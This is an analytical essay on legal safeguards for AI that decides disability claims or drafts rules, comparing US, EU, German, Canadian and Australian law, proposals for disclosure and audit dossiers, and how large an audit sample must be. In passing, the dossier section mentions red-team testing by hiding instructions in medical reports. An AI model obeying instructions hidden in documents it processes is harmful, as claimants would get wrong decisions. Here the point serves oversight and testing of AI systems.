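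The United States has no general equivalent of Article 22. The White House budget office's memorandum M-25-21, issued in April 2025, instead tells agencies how to manage "high-impact" AI. Agencies must test it before use, assess its impact, monitor it, train its operators, and provide human oversight and a way to appeal. An agency's chief AI officer can waive these requirements. A claimant generally can't sue to enforce a memorandum, and the budget office can replace it without Congress's approval.

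| Law or policy | What it applies to | AI that decides disability claims? | AI that drafts disability rules? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22 | Significant, solely automated decisions about a person | Yes | No |
| EU AI Act's high-risk duties | Listed uses, including benefit decisions | From December 2027 | No |
| German procedure law | Fully automated decisions in individual cases | Yes, under the provision for social benefits | No |
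| Canada's directive | Administrative decisions about a client | Yes | No |
| US memorandum M-25-21 | AI that is the principal basis for an action with serious effects | Yes | Arguably |

The American memorandum is a partial exception because its definition refers to actions as well as decisions. A rule that ends 5,000 people's payments is an action with serious effects. But if an official chose the policy and an AI only wrote the text, the agency could reasonably argue that the official's choice was the principal basis for the rule.

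### Getting agencies to say when AI helped write a rule

Most of the safeguards on AI-drafted rules therefore have to come from general administrative law. In the United States, these are notice and comment, where it applies, and the requirement to give good reasons. They are considerable safeguards, and most people whose claims are refused would welcome them. But they date from before anyone needed to ask whether a person had written the rule.

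In *Seeking Disclosure of AI Usage in Agency Rulemaking*, Ascher proposes using existing law to find out whether an agency used AI in making a rule. US courts already require agencies to disclose the "critical factual material" behind a proposed rule and to explain the assumptions and methods of any computer model they use. Members of the public can therefore ask about AI in their comments, and the agency probably has to give a reasoned answer.

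Ascher's organization, Governing for Impact, tried this with a proposal to reclassify some career officials. It asked the Office of Personnel Management eleven questions, including which AI product the agency had used, what prompts staff had entered, what output they got, and how they had checked it. The approach takes almost no resources, but Ascher concedes that existing law may not require disclosure of every use. The legal argument for disclosure is strong if an AI estimated how many people would lose benefits, since that estimate is evidence for the rule, but weaker if the AI only wrote the preamble.

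Another problem is that an agency may delete its AI prompts before the comment period ends. The US Department of Transportation deletes them after seven days, and people usually have at least 30 days to comment. If asked for the prompts, an agency with such a policy could truthfully answer that it no longer has them.

A bill in Congress, the REAL Act, would require federal officials to disclose AI-generated content in their publications, according to Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026). This would help only if "publications" includes proposed rules. Another House bill would increase AI's role by having the White House budget office use an AI tool every year to find redundant and outdated regulations, though each agency would decide what to do about them (FedScoop, 2026).

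One existing safeguard applies to the model itself, whatever the agency uses it for. According to Government Executive, a 2025 executive order directs agencies to buy AI that is "ideologically neutral" and "truth-seeking". But that requirement can't settle how generous a disability benefit should be, because the question has no neutral answer.

### Australia's bill

In Australia, a system needs express legal authority from Parliament to make an administrative decision, according to the Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026), which is written for officials who commission legislation. Senate committees look closely at any proposal to automate discretion, and ask whether the system might apply fixed criteria to cases that deserve individual treatment. The authorizing law must also name a person, by position or title, who is ultimately responsible. However, the guidance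 allows the agency itself to fill that role if it is a separate legal entity, which undermines the purpose of naming a person.

These expectations didn't prevent problems in aged care. In November 2025, the government mandated a tool that sets how much support an older person receives. Assessors couldn't override it, even when it cut support for people whose health had worsened. By July 2026, a Senate inquiry had heard of 834 requests for internal review, according to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*. After a revolt in the Senate, the government agreed to a fix, but only for results that are "clearly incorrect".

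Kate Chaney, an independent member of Parliament, introduced the Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill on September 7, 2026. The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt* (2026) reports that the bill would carry out two recommendations of the Robodebt Royal Commission. Chaney says the government accepted both but has implemented neither.

According to a machine-written summary on OPAX, a parliamentary tracker, the *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026) would generally stop agencies from automating discretionary judgments. Agencies would also have to assess the risks before automating anything significant, tell people about automated decisions and explain them, and let officials override high-risk ones. The Commonwealth Ombudsman would audit the systems, and a public register would list them. The register would fill a gap in disclosure.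 iTnews reports that only four of 23 agencies authorized to automate decisions disclosed on their websites that they did so.

The bill grew out of a policy paper by Chaney (2026). *Fairer and Faster Government Decisions* points out that the government's existing AI policy doesn't apply to software without AI. That leaves out most automated decisions, including Robodebt's. The paper also proposes letting outside reviewers remake a high-risk decision instead of running the software again. This would solve the problem that many disability insurance participants may face under the new budget process.

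The paper also suggests publishing each system's weights and test results. Publishing weights makes sense for a simple scoring tool, because a claimant can see how many points each answer earns. She would learn almost nothing from a language model's billions of weights, and the supplier would be unlikely to agree to publish them. The test results would be far more useful.

The bill concerns decisions about people, so it wouldn't help with AI-drafted rules. It also may not pass. Kate Chaney's *Push for path to appeal computer-determined health care* (2026), a summary of a press report, says the government is unlikely to support the bill because it is developing its own safeguards. The government had already consulted the public on these through the Attorney-General's Department's *Automated Decision-Making Reform* (2024), and that consultation closed in January 2025.

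From December 10, 2026, Australian privacy law will require organizations to disclose when they use personal information in automated systems that make, or substantially help to make, decisions that significantly affect individuals (Wright, 2026, *Know your ADM*).

### Caputo's three types of decision

The laws above distinguish decisions mainly by whom they affect, whereas Caputo distinguishes three types of question an agency might be answering and gives AI a different role in each.

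The first type is high-volume decisions with little discretion, such as benefit claims and permits, where the agency matches facts to criteria it can state in advance. Caputo thinks AI could do much of this work, flag unusual cases and explain refusals. He also thinks putting the decisions in one system makes oversight easier, because a court's correction to the system reaches every later case, while correcting one biased official among thousands doesn't change what the others do.

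The second type is technical rules, such as air-quality standards, which require an agency to combine scientific evidence, economic forecasts and policy. AI can't remove scientific uncertainty, so Caputo would use it to make the evidence easier to understand and check. A chatbot could explain a proposed rule to the people it affects, cite the document behind each statement, and help them turn a complaint into a comment the agency has to answer. Because an agency could use its chatbot as propaganda, Caputo would require the chatbot to present credible alternatives with the best arguments for them.

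The third type is choices between values, such as how much privacy to give up for security. Caputo doesn't want AI to make these choices, because technical skill can't give them democratic legitimacy. Instead, AI should show who would win and lose under each option, and how the result changes under different assumptions.

This is a better guide than the distinction between cases and rules, but a single task can contain all three types. Setting a walking threshold involves both a technical estimate and a value choice. A disability claim may require a routine check of the claimant's age and then a judgment about whether she can "reliably" walk 200 meters.

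Caputo uses disability claims as an example of the first type, which requires clear criteria. That seems optimistic, because US disability judges disagree much more than they should if the criteria were that clear. An agency could sort claims first and let AI handle the ones that officials consistently decide the same way. But someone has to do the sorting, and if a model wrongly treats a claim about bad days as routine, it will decide the claim without anyone noticing that the decision involved a value choice.

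### A dossier for courts to examine

Caputo would also require a "Model and System Dossier" whenever an agency relies on a new AI system to decide cases or make rules. The dossier would become part of the administrative record, so people could challenge a decision or rule by arguing that the dossier was inadequate. It would be longer for systems with more serious effects.

For the disability model, the dossier would start with what the system does, whether officials can overrule it, and how often they do. It would describe the training data and its known gaps, and give error rates for different groups of claimants. Testers would report how they tried to make the model fail, for example by hiding instructions in medical reports, and what the agency did about the weaknesses they found. The agency would explain how it monitors the model and how far anyone can reconstruct the reasons for a decision.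 A log would record every update, including any large enough to count as a material model change. The dossier would also name the responsible officials and list what kinds of information the supplier refuses to disclose.

Many of these items already appear in government guidance, but courts could enforce Caputo's version. It is also one of the few proposals that cover rule-making, though it suits case decisions better. An error rate is more informative about a model that decides 100,000 similar claims than about one that has drafted a single disability rule. Caputo's list also omits the prompts behind a particular draft, which Ascher's questions cover. A court would probably learn more from those prompts than from a description of the training data.

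US courts have traditionally deferred to agencies' expertise, but in *Loper Bright* (2024) the Supreme Court ended deference to their interpretations of the law. Under Caputo's proposal, an agency with a good dossier could earn a different kind of deference, "deference to audit", by having its AI properly tested and independently checked. Judges would presume that the technical parts of the agency's work were reasonable. A challenger could still win by identifying a specific flaw, such as a bias the audit had missed, but not just by arguing that AI is untrustworthy.

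Caputo prefers this to having judges assess an AI's explanations, because those explanations may not reflect how the AI reached its answers. Judges also know how to check whether an agency followed a procedure, but most couldn't evaluate a language model themselves.

The proposal depends on good auditors. Caputo suggests combining audit units inside agencies, outside bodies such as the Government Accountability Office, and a central office that reviews the most important systems. Internal auditors alone wouldn't be enough, since they may share their colleagues' blind spots.

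Outside auditors can also fail, as Australia's Ombudsman did when it was misled about Robodebt. Under Caputo's presumption, judges would still have decided for themselves whether the scheme was legal, but its income averaging might have been harder to challenge as a technical method. An auditor who can test the system directly is harder to mislead than one who relies on officials' descriptions.

### Better decisions or better-looking reasons?

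In *A Busier Government, Not a Better One*, Broughel (2026) doubts that these tools would improve decisions. The paper replies to an essay in which Caputo argued that bureaucracy will survive and may grow alongside powerful AI. Broughel objects that Caputo describes what agencies could do with AI but not what officials want to do with it. An agency may publish reasons other than the ones it acted on. If officials' incentives stay the same, Broughel argues, AI will help them produce better-looking justifications for decisions they would have made anyway.

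Broughel also thinks AI could make public comments less informative to agencies. Writing a detailed comment used to take expertise and money, so a good one suggested that the sender knew something and had a stake in the rule. Now anyone can produce one cheaply. Agencies may respond by discounting all comments, and knowledgeable people may then stop sending them. Broughel cites an investigation by New York's attorney general, which found that nearly 18 million of the 22 million comments on the repeal of US net neutrality rules in 2017 were fabricated, before language models could write plausible ones.

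This would be a loss, because comments change rules. In a survey by the Government Accountability Office, almost all of 52 agency offices reported that comments had led to at least some substantive changes. Caputo proposes checking that each comment comes from a real person. That would remove comments from invented senders, but it wouldn't stop a real company from submitting 500 pages of impressive but worthless analysis.

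In a reply published as a note above Broughel's article, Caputo accepts that agencies need the right incentives and that legal reforms are probably necessary. But Caputo thinks powerful AI could itself create some of those incentives, because Congress, courts and the public could use it to examine what agencies do. For example, an official is less likely to publish a weak cost estimate if any journalist can have an AI check it the same day.

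That works for flaws an outsider can see. An AI could recalculate the disability estimate, look for evidence the agency left out, and show that the conclusion depends on one doubtful assumption. It couldn't discover that officials came up with their reasons after making the choice unless the agency kept and released the evidence. Broughel's objection is therefore stronger for rules, which courts judge largely by the agency's stated reasons, than for case decisions, where an auditor can ignore the reasons and check whether the right people got paid.

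### How many files must an auditor read?

When officials redecide a random sample of claims to estimate a model's error rate, the number they need, n, depends on the expected error rate p and the margin of error d:

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²

The 1.96 gives 95% confidence, meaning that about 95 of every 100 such audits would come within the margin. To estimate an error rate of about 3% to within one percentage point, the officials need

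1.96² × 0.03 × 0.97 / 0.01² ≈ 1,120 claims

At three hours each, reviewing the sample would take two officials a little less than a year. The same sample would be enough for a scheme with a million claims. This supports Caputo's hope that the cost of overseeing AI can grow more slowly than the amount of work it does. Caputo says the proposal fails otherwise. There is less reason for optimism about rules, because an expert has to read each one carefully.

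However, officials can learn little about small groups from the sample. Suppose 1% of claimants, or 1,000 people a year, have a particular rare illness. Only about 11 of them will be in the sample. If the model gets 15% of their claims wrong, officials will find no errors among the 11 in about one audit in six. If they find one error, the group's true error rate could be anything from under 1% to about 41%.

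Estimating this group's error rate to within one point would mean reading more than half of its claims, but the agency can notice a serious problem with less precision. If officials read 200 of the group's claims, they should find about 30 errors if the error rate is 15%, compared with six if it is 3%. The extra work would take about 600 hours. The agency also has to know which groups to check, and it has to weight each group properly when it calculates the overall rate, or the extra files will distort the result.

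Reviewers' mistakes can matter more than sample size. If reviewers catch every real error but also mark 2% of correct decisions as wrong, a model that errs in 3% of cases will appear to err in about 4.9%. Reading more files won't correct this, but having two officials independently decide each file would help.

An audit can also reveal a de facto rule if someone reads the disagreements as well as counting them. About 45 of the 1,120 claims will come from people with bad days, and the model refuses them all. If the reviewers would grant half of these claims, they will disagree with the model on 22 or 23, which adds two percentage points to the overall error rate. Sorting the disagreements by subject shows that the model applies a rule nobody adopted.

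### Dividing the work between people and AI

An agency can also protect itself by choosing which parts of the work to give to AI. Each arrangement below keeps different independent checks, meaning checks by a person or system that is unlikely to repeat the original mistake.

| Division of labor | Independent checks it keeps | Independent checks it loses |
|---|---|---|
| People write the rule and AI applies it | Public debate about the rule, and audits and appeals of the decisions | Officials who notice in individual cases that the rule works badly |
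| AI drafts the rule, people enact it and simple code applies it | Officials' review of the text, and code that outsiders can trace | The thinking people do when they write, and judgment in unusual cases |
| People write the rule, AI tests it on old claims and people apply it | All the usual ones, with an extra test before the rule takes effect | None, unless officials treat the test as approval |
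| AI writes the rule and applies it | Public debate, audits and appeals, if people still run them | A separate reader who has to work out what the text means |

When people write the rule and AI applies it, publicly accountable officials choose the 200-meter threshold. But if the threshold is bad, the agency no longer has a thousand officials who see the consequences and complain to their managers. It would have to look for problems deliberately, for example by reading a sample of refusals every month and checking whether the rule itself produced sensible results.

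Having simple code apply an AI-drafted rule makes hidden policies less likely. Anyone can run the code on an invented claim and trace the result, and if the code doesn't match the enacted text, a careful reader can prove it. Robodebt shows that simple code can still do enormous harm, but critics could work out what was wrong because the code was simple. Simple code suits a benefit that depends on age and income. It can't decide whether someone walks 200 meters "reliably", so the drafter would have to replace that word with something countable, such as the number of days in a month. That could exclude people the original word was meant to protect.

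Using AI to test a draft is the easiest of these to check. Suppose officials are considering lowering the threshold from 200 meters to 150. An AI applies both versions to 10,000 old claims and lists 500 people who would lose the benefit. Officials can read 100 of those files and sample the other 9,500 claims for anyone the AI missed. They may find that many of the 500 have heart disease and can walk 180 meters only by stopping to rest, which none of the drafters had considered.

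The test can miss problems because old files contain only the information requested on the old form and leave out people who never applied. People may also behave differently under the new rule. But the public can still raise missed problems in comments, and officials may still notice them when they decide claims. The main danger is that officials become less careful because the draft has "passed".

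When officials apply a rule someone else wrote, they find its gaps and ask what it means. Letting one AI both write and apply the rule removes this check. A model that drafted "cannot reliably walk 200 meters" may interpret that phrase the same way every time, so nobody asks what it means. Using a second model to apply the rule would help somewhat, but different models often make the same mistakes.

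An agency that wants AI to write rules and decide cases could ask a few officials who had no part in the drafting to decide 100 old claims using only the published rule. If their decisions differ from the model's, either the officials have misread the rule or the model is applying one that the public has never seen.
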